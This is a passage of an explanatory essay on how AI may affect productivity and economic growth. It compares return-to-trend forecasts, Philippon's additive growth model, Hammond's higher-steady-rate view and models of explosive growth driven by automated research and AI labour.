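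Several other forecasts fall within these ranges. Cunningham lists about 0.2 points a year for Europe from IMF economists and 0.3 for the euro area from a paper for the European Central Bank. America's Congressional Budget Office includes 0.1 points a year in its forecast for 2026–2036, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. Jonathan Haskel and Carol Corrado base their estimate on firms' investment in software, data and other intangible assets rather than on task ratings. Their central estimate is up to 1 point a year of labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to the abstract for a lecture by Haskel, MS2Discovery's *AI as an Innovation*.

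Higher estimates often leave out a discount for tasks that AI cannot do profitably. For example, a 2023 Brookings paper by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek multiplied a 30% gain for cognitive workers by their 60% share of the economy to get 18% over ten years. Goldman Sachs forecast a boost of 1.5 points a year for ten years, also in 2023, but starting only once businesses have widely adopted AI. The forecasts are also not all independent. Cunningham notes that economists at the Bank for International Settlements based their assumed boost of 1.5 points a year on the Goldman Sachs and Brookings papers.

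A higher estimate for the decade is consistent with a return to trend. Aghion and Bunel, whose estimate is large, describe the gain from adopting AI as transitory. They made a second estimate by comparing AI with earlier surges in productivity growth. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% during electrification in 1921–32, then fell to 1.4% in 1933–38. In the United States it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% in the computer era, then fell to 1.0%. Growth was slower after each surge than before it, though the last European figure comes from the Depression years.

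### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

All these calculations treat AI like the light bulb, which raised growth only until it was widely adopted. Baily and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI is more like the dynamo, which led to a series of new inventions, or the microscope, which made research more efficient.

Their strongest evidence that generative AI is a dynamo is its continuing improvement. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months up to 2024. The price of a trillion calculations per second on a graphics chip fell from $1,163 in 2007 to $20 in 2024. They also find many follow-on inventions, such as software that writes up a doctor's notes from a recorded conversation, and robots that respond to text, images and sensor readings together. Wide adoption by firms was the hardest of their three tests to meet in 2025, when few companies other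 than the largest had put AI into their main operations.

Baily and colleagues think the case for AI as a microscope is also strong, but their evidence shows mainly that researchers use AI. Scientists accounted for 6.4% of requests to Anthropic's model Claude and 0.9% of American employment, but tasks directly related to scientific discovery made up only 0.9% of all requests. About 60 listed companies a quarter mentioned AI on their earnings calls in connection with research. AI patents rose by half after 2018, but a patent on an AI method is evidence of research into AI, not necessarily of faster research in other fields.

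None of this measures how much AI increases researchers' rate of discovery. Early versions of the paper cited a study that reported a large acceleration in materials science. The study's university and prominent researchers later questioned whether it was genuine. Baily and colleagues then withdrew the citation and called for credible evidence on the point.

These economists class AI with the dynamo and the microscope, but their forecast is cautious. They expect AI to make a "noteworthy" contribution to the level of labour productivity, and say that its size and timing could vary widely.

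### Better tools and continuing savings

The experiments behind the cost savings mostly tested tools from 2023 or earlier. The writers used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and the programmers used an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. The task ratings also describe the language models of 2023. By late 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the savings from a tool that suggests the next few lines of code are a poor guide to the savings from these models.

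In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected a TFP gain of roughly 0.55% over the decade (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He holds that most studies cover easy, well-defined tasks, that AI is still poor at hard ones, and that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

This defence is weaker than it was in 2024, because a day's programming is not an easy task. It still has some force outside software, where it is often harder to check whether work is correct. Imas observes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that even within software, a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to attend meetings and wait for colleagues to review the code. Imas expects AI agents and reorganisation to reduce these delays.

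More optimistic assumptions would make Acemoglu's estimate much larger, but growth would still return to its old rate. Suppose 60% of output is exposed to AI, all of it is worth automating, and AI saves 80% of the labour cost. With labour at 57% of costs, total costs fall by 27%, so the same resources produce about 38% more. Spread evenly over ten years, that adds 3.2 percentage points a year. An economy that had been growing at 2% a year would grow at more than 5% for a decade and then return to 2%. The age of the studies is a good reason to distrust the small estimates, but it doesn't show that growth will stay high.

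Jones and Tonetti question whether automation brings a one-time saving at all. In their framework, a firm hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the task then improves at the pace of machines instead of the pace of people. They find that machines have been improving at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people across the sectors they studied.

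If AI takes over tasks that make up 10% of costs, and productivity in those tasks then grows 3 percentage points a year faster, TFP growth rises by 0.3 points a year. That is about eight times the lasting effect Arnon estimates, and it continues for as long as those tasks keep improving faster and keep their share of costs. Arnon has labour savings stop rising at 40%, which amounts to assuming that AI eventually stops getting cheaper relative to people. He gives no evidence for a limit at that point. A better argument for a return to trend is that tasks that become very cheap may also become a very small part of total costs, in which case further improvements hardly matter.

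### New products and faster research

Arnon says his projection leaves out changes in product quality, new products and kinds of work, and AI's effect on innovation. Acemoglu's formula has similar gaps. It measures the gains from doing more cheaply what the economy already does, so a formula of this kind applied to the early internet would have included the savings on postage but missed online search.

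Acemoglu himself considers new tasks the more promising route. He told Lichtenberg that the best use of AI would be to let workers do things they could not do before, and gave podcasts as an example of a new service that greatly expanded demand for news. He doubts whether companies are developing AI for that purpose. His low estimate is therefore partly a judgement about the industry's choices, which could change.

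Faster research is the more serious omission, because it could raise the growth rate itself. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Acemoglu for claiming to cover AI's effects on the whole economy while dismissing faster research in a single sentence. It suggests that even a mild change, such as more fields of science relying on computing power, could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel also expect AI's help with new ideas to raise growth permanently. They decline to say by how much, and warn that a list of several million promising materials is of little use until someone tests them in a laboratory.

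History gives some reason to doubt that better research tools are enough to raise long-run growth. Baily and colleagues list other inventions that made research more productive, including the corporate laboratory (1900), the mainframe computer (1964), the DNA sequencer (1973) and the personal computer (1981). All of them arrived while American output per person was growing at about 2% a year, and the long-run rate did not rise. Someone who expects growth to return to trend can therefore accept that AI, like the microscope, makes research more productive, as long as it speeds up research no more than those tools did.

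## The view that growth settles at a higher rate

Hammond accepts much of the case for a return to the old growth rate, but not its conclusion. His argument in the Foundation for American Innovation essay has five steps:

1. In the long run, living standards depend on TFP, because adding more machines and workers brings diminishing returns.
2. AI is a general-purpose technology, and earlier ones raised the amount that TFP gains each year.
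3. AI will spread in a series of S-curves, which add up to a temporary surge in growth.
4. The more dramatic the surge, the sooner it ends, because the economy reaches its new limit sooner.
5. Growth then settles at a steady rate above the old one.

Hammond relies partly on evidence about migrants for the first step. People who move from poor countries to the United States immediately close 40% or more of the wage gap with Americans, though their education and skills have not changed. He concludes that America is rich mainly because of its technology and institutions.

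Adoption of AI is enough to produce the surge in step 3 but not the higher steady rate in step 5, because adoption alone raises the level of output, not its long-run growth rate. For growth to settle at a higher rate after everyone has adopted AI, either TFP must make larger gains every year than it did before, or research effort must keep growing faster than it used to.

Hammond's essay also describes three different long-run outcomes. In one passage, growth reaches "a higher balanced growth rate". In another, incomes keep rising from a higher base "even as the growth rate trends to zero". Near the end, he expects an "absurdly high, but asymptotic, standard of living", which means growth eventually stops. He reasons that AI can't cure cancer twice, just as nobody can discover Maxwell's equations twice. Only the first passage describes a permanently higher growth rate. The second is probably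 closest to what he means, because it is the one he supports with data.

He doesn't seem to have changed his mind since 2023. In *The Narrow Path*, a later interview with the Center for Humane Technology, he called the Industrial Revolution "the first singularity" and asked whether growth could turn sharply upwards again. He thinks AGI is near and expects a transition about as large as the Industrial Revolution in much less time. This is consistent with a dramatic surge, but he gave no growth rate. His profile page at the Foundation for American Innovation (2026) lists recent articles on export controls, AI consciousness and Chinese industrial policy, but none on growth.

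The economist Matt Clancy takes a similar middle position in *The Great Inflection?*, his published debate with Besiroglu. He thinks growth will very likely pick up, but gives explosive growth only a 10–20% chance.

### The evidence for additive growth

Hammond took his second step, and the idea that TFP grows by addition, from the economist Thomas Philippon. In *Additive Growth* (2022), Philippon rejects the usual assumption that TFP grows by a steady percentage. With American TFP set to 1 in 1947, he finds that it rose by about 0.0245 a year, which was 2.45% in the first year but half that by the late 1980s, when TFP had doubled. On this account, the slowdown in American productivity growth that has puzzled economists for decades occurred because a constant yearly gain is a smaller percentage of a larger total.

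A straight line and a gentle exponential curve fit past data about equally well, so Philippon compares them by how well they forecast. When both are fitted to data from 1947 to 1983, the straight line predicts TFP quite well up to 2019, while the exponential curve predicts far too much. Philippon then repeats the test year by year with data back to 1890. The exponential model's errors are about a quarter larger than the straight line's when forecasting ten years ahead, and over 40% larger at twenty years. The straight line also does better in each of the 23 countries with long records. It even fits Taiwan, where TFP rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017.

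The models also differ in how much an early start matters. If America's 1930s productivity boom had come twenty years sooner, Philippon calculates, exponential growth would have made TFP today 58% higher and output per hour twice as high, because every later gain would have built on the larger base. Under additive growth, TFP would be only 10% higher. He finds the exponential figures implausible.

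The line does bend occasionally. Philippon finds three breaks since 1600, using Britain as the leading economy before the First World War and the United States afterwards:

| Break | Yearly gain before | Yearly gain after | Growth rate just after the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, about 1650 | 0 | 0.0014 | 0.35% |
| Britain, about 1830 | 0.0014 | 0.0058 | 0.82% |
| United States, about 1933 | 0.017 | 0.057 | 3.26% |

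(These figures set TFP to 1 in 1890, which is why the American gain after 1933 is 0.057 and not 0.0245.)

Philippon links the 1933 break to the large-scale use of electricity and the internal combustion engine, and the 1830 break to the industrial revolutions. The earliest break is harder to explain because his British figures are based on output per person, without data on working hours, so people may simply have been working more.

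Philippon later tested the idea more formally with Callum Jones and David López-Salido in *Is Growth Additive?* (2026). They start in 1890 with a weight of 10% on the additive model, then shift weight towards whichever model makes better ten-year forecasts. The weight on the additive model stays near 10% until about the 1970s and is close to 100% by 2022. The shift takes so long partly because the break in the 1930s looks like the acceleration that an exponential model predicts. Robert Solow, whose work in the 1950s made exponential growth the standard assumption, had data only for 1909–49. Jones and colleagues find that those years could not have settled the question.

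Ten-year productivity forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters match the additive model closely, even though economics textbooks teach the exponential one.

The result is a little narrower than the title suggests. Jones and colleagues reject strongly exponential growth, but say a model with a gentler upward curve could still be right. China's record is inconclusive. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, they call American growth "conditionally additive".

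### What a steeper line would do

Suppose AI doubles the yearly gain in American TFP from 2026 onwards. On Philippon's trend line, TFP in 2026 is about 2.94 and grows by 0.0245, or 0.83%. Doubling the gain to 0.049 would raise that year's growth rate to 1.67%.

| Year | TFP growth without AI | TFP growth with a doubled gain | TFP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.83% | 1.67% | 1.0 times |
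| 2056 | 0.67% | 1.11% | 1.2 times |
| 2086 | 0.56% | 0.83% | 1.3 times |
| 2126 | 0.45% | 0.63% | 1.5 times |
| 2226 | 0.31% | 0.38% | 1.6 times |

After 60 years, the growth rate is back where it started. It is still higher than it would have been without AI, but that gap also shrinks as both rates approach zero. TFP slowly approaches twice the level it would otherwise have reached. A permanently steeper line therefore produces only a very slow level effect in percentage terms, which is not enough for Hammond's fifth step.

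His fourth step does hold if growth is additive, because when TFP rises in a straight line, faster growth fades sooner even without a limit on the total gain. If TFP is growing at a rate g, it takes 1/g years to double, and by then the growth rate has halved. A growth rate of 1% a year therefore takes 100 years to halve, while a rate of 10% takes ten years.

This also gives a rough test of explosive growth. For output per person to rise by 30% a year, with capital keeping pace and α at one third, TFP must grow by about 20% a year. AI would have to make the yearly gain in TFP 24 times as large, and growth would still halve within five years. The breaks of 1830 and 1933 made the gain roughly three to four times as large. If AI matched the 1933 break, TFP growth would jump to about 2.8%, then halve by the early 2060s, and output per person would eventually grow by around 4% a year. That seems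 a fair guess at Hammond's forecast in numbers.

A permanently higher average rate would require a series of breaks. If one arrived every 100 years and reset TFP growth to 3.26%, as in 1933, TFP would rise 4.3-fold in a century, an average of about 1.5% a year. If AI caused breaks to arrive every 50 years, the average would be just under 2%.

### Doubts about the straight line

In The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, Jason Crawford calls the evidence for the twentieth century compelling, but he thinks the theory leaves out the most interesting part, when the breaks come and how big they are. Philippon suggests a constant chance of 0.5–1% a year that a new technology resets the line. But growth over many centuries has been faster than exponential, so the breaks should have become larger and more frequent. There have been only three breaks, too few to test this. They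 did get larger, and the gap between them fell from about 180 years to about 100, but there has been none in the 93 years since 1933. At a 1% chance per year, a gap at least that long would happen about 39% of the time.

Crawford also asks why computers didn't raise the yearly gain. This is the most damaging question for Hammond, because computers are a general-purpose technology too. If they left the yearly gain roughly unchanged, then being a general-purpose technology isn't enough to raise it, and Hammond needs a separate reason to think AI will resemble electricity more than computers. Crawford does allow that computers may still raise it, since electricity took decades to do so.

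The effect of a break may also fade. Philippon leaves open whether a general-purpose technology permanently raises the yearly gain. He speculates that productivity growth slowed in the late 1970s because the effects of electricity were fading, and picked up in the late 1980s because of information technology. If so, AI might only replace the fading effect of an earlier technology.

Tyler Cowen worries instead, in Marginal Revolution's *Additive Growth*, that the model fits TFP better than it fits GDP, which until recently did look exponential in rich countries. Philippon can explain part of the difference, because firms add capital as TFP rises in a straight line, and this makes output per person curve upwards. He finds that a quadratic curve fits 130 years of American output per person slightly better than an exponential one. His TFP figures also include the gains from a better-educated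 workforce, and without them TFP grows more slowly than linearly. He concedes that the United States may not be able to repeat the twentieth century's rise in schooling, so even the additive forecast could be too high.

Cowen also wonders whether TFP is a "meaning-poor residual". If more innovation now reaches firms inside the equipment they buy, statisticians will count more of it as investment, and TFP will look weaker than it is. This could easily happen with AI, since firms pay for it partly through spending on chips and data centres. Output growth could then speed up even if TFP kept rising in a straight line.

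All the evidence for additive growth also comes from economies in which people did the research.

### Faster research

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* points out that AI may also change how people find new ideas. Philippon himself allows for this possibility. He argues that growth becomes exponential only when each advance helps produce the next. A microscope that leads to new medicines doesn't produce exponential growth, because the medicines don't help anyone build better microscopes. He can hardly think of an example of such feedback outside computer manufacturing, and in services he calls it "all but impossible short of a true AI revolution".

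Economists often describe research with a semi-endogenous growth model, in which the long-run growth rate depends on how fast research effort grows and not on how large it is. A simple version is

growth rate of TFP = c · R / A^β

R is research effort, c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, each rise in TFP makes the next 1% more difficult. Growth can stay constant only if R rises as fast as A^β, which means β times as fast as A. Therefore

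long-run TFP growth = (1/β) × growth rate of research effort

The fraction 1/β is the returns to research, the percentage by which TFP eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%.

Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, whom Hammond quotes, estimated in 2020 that American research productivity halves every 13 years. To keep growth constant, the country therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years, which means increasing it by about 5.3% a year, continuously compounded. Multiplying that 5.3% by their estimate of the returns to research, 0.32, gives TFP growth of 1.7% a year.

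Now suppose AI makes research effort ten times as large overnight, after which effort goes back to doubling every 13 years:

| Years after the jump | TFP growth per year | TFP compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 1.0 times |
| 5 | 5.5% | 1.4 times |
| 13 | 3.1% | 1.7 times |
| 26 | 2.2% | 1.9 times |
| Long run | 1.7% | 2.1 times |

The jump eventually doubles TFP, a gain equal to about 43 years of ordinary progress, and leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. The table is based on the assumptions that ten times the effort immediately yields ten times the ideas and that firms use those ideas at once. If researchers duplicate each other's work or firms take years to respond, the surge is lower and lasts longer, but the eventual gain in TFP is the same.

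Only faster growth in research effort raises the long-run growth rate. If research effort doubled every six and a half years instead of every 13, TFP growth would settle at 3.4%, and output per person would grow by about 5% a year on the new balanced growth path.

But Hammond can't easily use this mechanism, because he expects the returns to research to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. He compares AI workers with guest workers in Qatar, who are so plentiful that one more adds very little. If the returns to research fall to zero, long-run growth does too, however fast research effort rises.

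Some critics doubt that ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and his colleagues found that it takes 18 times as much research effort as in the 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Alexey Guzey and his co-authors reply that each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the one before, so the number added per researcher has gone up a lot. Both calculations are right, but the measure Bloom and his colleagues use is more relevant here because it is based on percentage growth, and the dispute is about whether the economy will grow by 2%, 5% or 30% a year.

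Jones and colleagues acknowledge that additive growth doesn't remove the problem either. Research effort has risen greatly since the 1930s, yet the yearly gain in TFP has hardly changed. Philippon suggests this may be because returns to new ideas diminish so strongly that steady percentage growth in research produces only a constant yearly gain. In that case, permanently doubling the yearly gain would require research effort to grow twice as fast permanently. The semi-endogenous model also requires permanently faster research growth, but the resulting increase in economic growth is larger.

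### Whether research effort can keep outgrowing the economy

Human research effort has grown partly because a rising share of people work in research. That share can't exceed 100%, so eventually the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. If the population grows by 0.5% a year, returns of 0.32 give long-run TFP growth of just 0.16% a year. AI might therefore have to supply a lot of extra research effort just to maintain current growth, because total effort would need to grow by about 4% a year for output per person to keep rising by 2%.

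AI research effort can grow much faster than that for a while, because it starts from a small share of the economy. But if it takes 1% of output and spending on it grows 10 percentage points a year faster than output, it would absorb the entire economy in about 46 years. Long before then, spending growth would have to slow to the growth rate of output. After that, research effort can outgrow the economy only if a given amount of AI research keeps getting cheaper.

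Call the yearly fall in that cost q. Research effort then grows at the growth rate of output plus q. With a fixed workforce and α at one third, output grows 1.5 times as fast as TFP, so

g_A = 0.32 × (1.5 g_A + q), and therefore g_A ≈ 0.62 q

If AI research gets 5% cheaper every year, total factor productivity grows by 3.1% a year and output per person by 4.6%. If the cost stops falling, growth fades. Growth can therefore hold steady at well above 2% as long as AI keeps getting cheaper at a steady pace.

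Computing has been getting cheaper much faster than 5% a year. The chip prices that Baily and colleagues cite fell by about 21% a year between 2007 and 2024, and better algorithms cut costs further. But those price declines came from research, and the chip industry needed ever more effort to sustain them. It would be circular to assume that q stays high forever to show that research effort can keep growing. A few decades of unusually fast growth look plausible on this evidence, but a permanently higher rate requires an assumption that nobody has tested.

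Restrepo (2025) models an economy with AGI in *We Won't be Missed*. Once computers can do all the work that growth depends on, output rises in proportion to computing power and labour, and expanding computing power drives growth. Economic growth could then settle at a higher rate if computing power expanded at a steady rate.

The steady path also depends on how much of production still needs people. The factor of 1.5 in the calculation above is 1/(1 − α), and α rises as machines replace labour. At α = 0.68, each 1% rise in output funds enough extra research to raise output by another 1%, so growth no longer settles at a steady rate. Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth keeps accelerating at this threshold. Growth can therefore settle at Hammond's higher rate only if labour, or something else the economy can't multiply, remains important enough to keep α below 0.68.

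## The view that growth keeps accelerating

Those who expect growth to keep accelerating point out that an economy can use its output to build AI workers, but it can't build human workers this way. The extra AI workers raise output, which can be used to build still more of them. Some do research, and their discoveries raise output further.

In his 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson compares this loop with one that ran for most of history. New ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. AI systems would take the place of the extra people.

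### Why the growth rate would rise

The threshold of 0.68 in the last section comes from this loop. Suppose AI can do all research and many other jobs, while the number of human workers stays the same. Then output follows

Y = A K^α

where K now includes AI workers as well as machines. The exponent α, about one third today, would reach 1 if AI could do every job. An economy could then copy every factory along with its staff and produce twice as much.

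TFP depends on research as before, with returns of about 0.32. If the economy spends steady shares of its output on capital and research, both grow as fast as output does. Call that rate g. Once TFP has caught up, output grows at

0.32g + αg = (α + 0.32)g

With α at one third, output grows at only 0.65g. That is slower than the spending behind it, so spending has to slow down too, and growth fades unless something outside the loop, such as a growing population, supports it. With α at 0.68, output grows just as fast as spending, and growth holds steady. With α at 0.9, inputs that grow by 5% a year produce output growth of 6.1%, which pays for inputs that grow by 6.1%, and the growth rate keeps rising. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input that money can buy more than doubles output.

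Unlike a surge from adoption, this loop has no fixed total gain to use up, since each rise in output pays for the next.

Erdil and Besiroglu prove the same condition in an appendix. They assume that ideas multiply everything else in production. In a more general version, where ideas are one input among several, they can guarantee explosive growth only if the returns to research exceed 0.5, and 0.32 is below that. The proof also omits wear and tear, which slows the acceleration but doesn't change the threshold.

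### How fast it would rise

Once an economy passes the threshold, its growth accelerates, but the acceleration can be very slow. If doubling research effort doubles the flow of ideas, the growth rate in Erdil and Besiroglu's equations rises in proportion to output raised to the power (α + 0.32 − 1)/(α + 0.32). The table applies this formula to an economy already on its accelerating path, ignoring wear and tear.

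| α | Years for growth to go from 3% to 30% | Years from 10% to 30% | Rise in output between 10% and 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1,500 | 340 | more than 10²² times |
| 0.8 | 280 | 62 | 13,000 times |
| 0.9 | 170 | 37 | 270 times |
| 1.0 | 120 | 28 | 65 times |

In an economy just above the threshold, the acceleration would be barely noticeable. Even if AI could do every job, growth that started at 3% would take over a century to reach 30%. Explosive growth this century therefore requires either a quick jump in growth to about 10% or returns to research well above 0.32. People who hold this view have arguments for both.

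The jump could come from cheap AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if AI can do every job, growth can be explosive even with no technological progress at all. With American figures for capital, labour and output, they get approximately

growth rate = 1,262 × s / c^0.7

where s is the share of income that the economy saves and c is the cost in dollars of the hardware that runs one AI worker. They estimate c at $15,000, from the price of a leading AI chip in 2023 and a guess that the human brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the economy saves 20% of its income, growth is 30% a year.

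The result is very sensitive to c. If the brain does ten times as many operations, which is at the high end of the estimates Erdil and Besiroglu cite, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth is only 6%. If each AI worker also needs a $100,000 robot (roughly the price they give for an industrial welding robot), growth is about 7%. Chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would offset the higher operation count in a little over eight years. Robot prices may take longer to fall enough. Delays in investment also matter. With a typical delay of just over three years, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives 19% growth instead of 30%, although they calculate that delays make little difference.

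Trammell and Korinek also find that automating production raises growth more reliably than automating research does. In a wide range of models, growth rises dramatically when machines can make more machines. Automating research speeds up this rise, but may not be enough to cause it without automated production.

Erdil and Besiroglu's remaining argument for 30% growth rests on a very large one-time gain from rapid automation, such as the hundredfold rise described earlier. They consider this the weakest of their three arguments. Such a gain would be a surge in Hammond's sense, but much bigger.

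### Models built since 2023

*GATE* (2025) describes a full simulation of the world economy with cheap AI labour, built by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In the model, society divides its output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and AI research. More computing power lets AI do more tasks and supplies more AI workers for each task, and part of the extra output goes back into computing. The model leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI.

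Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the model's default settings, growth can pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. They then made the model more pessimistic in three ways: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who lose their jobs to AI never find other work. Growth was still 12% a year at 40% automation and still became explosive around full automation.

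In the default run, the world economy also grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The best level of AI investment for 2025 in that run is $25 trillion, or about a quarter of world output. The largest plan they mention, OpenAI's Stargate project, was for $500 billion. Part of the gap arises because the model assumes a single planner who chooses all investment for the good of consumers. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the rest. They take it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but admit that investors may see something the model lacks. Because the model is so far off about the present, it is a poor guide to timing. Its more useful result is that several plausible obstacles together reduced growth only to 12%, not to 3%.

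*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) considers better returns to research. The figure of 0.32 is an average for the whole economy, and research on computer chips has had much higher returns. Chips and algorithms determine how much AI labour a dollar buys. In the paper's model, progress in one field also helps researchers in others. Growth becomes explosive when these links between fields, together with the money that higher output provides for research, outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

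They find that AI needs to take over only 13% of the tasks people now do, if it does so equally in every sector, including research. A simplified calculation shows how the figure can be so low. It assumes that the returns to research are 5 for chips and 1.2 for algorithms, and that AI does 13% of the work in every sector.

1. Output rises by 1%, and spending on chips rises with it.
2. The extra AI workers improve chips and algorithms, which makes AI labour cheaper. Once this loop has run its course, the economy has 5.2% more AI labour.
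3. Ordinary capital adds 0.33% to output, AI workers in production add 0.45%, and AI researchers in the rest of the economy add 0.22%.

The total is 1%, so the loop just sustains itself. Without any improvement in chips and algorithms, AI would have to do about two thirds of the work for that to happen.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods. The steady growth rate doubles at 8% automation, so the last few points before 13% matter a great deal. In one simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. Economists call this a singularity, which means that the model no longer applies.

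These figures depend on the simple version of the model, which generously assumes that plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce human labour, so tasks that only people can do never hold back the rest. Davidson and colleagues say that such bottlenecks matter, and that when they are included, growth stays explosive only if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. They also note that an economy close to the threshold could take many decades to explode, as in the table above.

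The software part of the loop could in principle run with a fixed stock of chips. An algorithm that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, progress speeds up by itself. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance of this at about 50%. It puts the chance at about 65% for better chip designs alone and about 80% for producing more chips. These estimates are for faster AI progress, not faster economic growth.

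A feedback loop is not enough by itself to keep growth accelerating. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which have long helped engineers design better chips. It also points out that AI researchers need computing power for experiments and data for training, and a shortage of either could slow them down no matter how many there are.

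### The argument from past accelerations

Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated about an 80% chance that AI able to push world growth to 20–30% a year would arrive by 2100. Davidson asked whether economics gave strong reasons to think this was too high, a narrower question than his title suggests, and concluded that it didn't. His figure of more than 10% for explosive growth is a minimum, which he got by multiplying his one-in-three chance by a chance of more than 30% that good enough AI arrives in time. In his description of one appendix, he gives his own estimate as about 30%.

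He argues partly from the historical record, in which the second tenfold rise in the growth rate took far less time than the first. His colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to output since 10,000 BCE, and the curve reaches infinity in 2047. In a fuller version of Roodman's model, the first year of explosive growth comes around 2043, with an 80% chance that it falls between 2034 and 2065.

Davidson doesn't trust those dates because models of this kind typically imply that the world economy should already be growing by about 7% a year. When he adjusts for the slower growth of the past twenty years, the predicted explosion comes about 40 years later.

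He does think the underlying mechanism is real. Michael Kremer compared five regions that were cut off from one another for thousands of years, and found that their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500. But growth around the Industrial Revolution rose faster than Roodman's model can explain, which suggests a single large jump rather than a smooth acceleration. The formula behind the table also makes growth rise too slowly. Even with α at 1, growth would take over 1,200 years to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Either ideas used to be much easier to find or something else also raised growth.

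Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, thinks the tenfold increases are misleading. If growth was once 0.03%, it has already risen a hundredfold, and if it was once zero, the increase is infinite, but that doesn't imply that infinite growth comes next. Jones considers it solid that growth has risen by about three percentage points, and he sees nothing in history that resembles a rise of nearly thirty.

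Davidson agreed that the ratio depends on the starting point and said he now relied on it less. He suggested counting only growth rates that lasted while the economy doubled several times, which rules out starting points close to zero. He also asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600. One says, correctly as it turned out, that growth has gone up tenfold before and could do so again. The other replies that it has only ever risen by 0.3 percentage points, so 3% is absurd.

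Jones also pointed out that a century of 30% growth would make people 250 billion times richer. He found a decade of it more plausible, and Davidson agreed that long periods are less likely than short ones. Neither defends the endless growth that people have often imagined from I.J. Good's idea of runaway machine intelligence. Their exchange suggests that the historical record is reason enough to take explosive growth seriously, but only weak evidence that it will happen.

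### Why growth stopped accelerating

Growth in the richest countries has stayed near 2% per person since 1900, although it should have kept accelerating if growth feeds on itself. Davidson attributes the steady rate to falling fertility. Until about 1880, higher output led to more people. After that, families in rich countries had fewer children as they became better off, so higher output made people richer instead. Labour no longer grew with output, so growth stopped accelerating.

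The condition derived above fits this account. When population grew with output, α covered labour as well as capital and was well above one third, because land was the main input that people couldn't increase. Once population stopped growing with output, α covered only capital, and α + 0.32 fell to about 0.65. In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu gives the same reason why electricity and computers didn't speed up growth. Neither could replace human labour in general, so the size of the population still determined how fast the economy grew.

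A rival explanation is that ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson found that, in several growth models, output would have kept accelerating even so if population had kept rising with output. He remains unsure, because the evidence for choosing between growth models is poor. He puts about 75% probability on the kind of model used here as an explanation of modern growth.

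Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs that computing would cause explosive economic growth. He ran seven tests on American data up to 2014. Five found no movement towards it, and the other two found movement so slow that explosive growth would not arrive until about 2100. These results led Davidson to lower his odds of explosive growth before 2040. But since 2022, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months, more than tripling each year, according to figures that Davidson and colleagues cite. This part of the economy is now growing explosively, though many small industries have done that without affecting overall growth.

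### Hammond's objections

In his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond objects that these models are fragile. In the simplest of them, growth is steady if α is exactly 1, fades if it is slightly lower, and accelerates toward infinity if it is slightly higher. He thinks explosive growth follows trivially from the assumption that workers can multiply without limit.

Once research is part of the loop, though, any α above 0.68 leads to explosive growth. Steady growth requires a precise balance, and Davidson cites a proof by Jakub Growiec that this is true of a wide class of growth models. This is a problem for Hammond, who expects growth to settle at a steady rate.

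He has a stronger case when he doubts that today's measurements will still hold in a very different economy. Economists estimated the 0.32 from a period of steady growth, when humans did the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns to research outside such periods as future work. If the returns were 0.1, AI would need to push α above 0.9, and even with α at 1, growth would take 73 years to rise from 10% to 30%, instead of 28 years.

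Hammond's other objection is that increasing returns in individual firms need not add up to accelerating growth across the economy. A pizzeria may have increasing returns, since more sales pay for better ovens and better ovens mean more pizza. But eventually customers want hamburgers instead, and the pizzeria's ideas are not much use for making those. In recent growth theories, new products and firms spread research more thinly in this way, which keeps growth steady.

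Davidson examined one of the best models of this type, by Pietro Peretto, and found strange implications. In it, the number of firms must grow faster than the population, and a government could make output infinite by banning new firms. He still counts the model as some evidence for steady growth. Unlike an idea about pizza, cheaper AI labour lowers costs in the hamburger restaurant too. Hammond's point is strongest for discoveries useful in only one industry and weakest for better chips and algorithms.

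### Nine obstacles and the odds

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine reasons why explosive growth might not happen even if AI could replace human labour. They roughly estimated how likely each was to be the one that prevents it.

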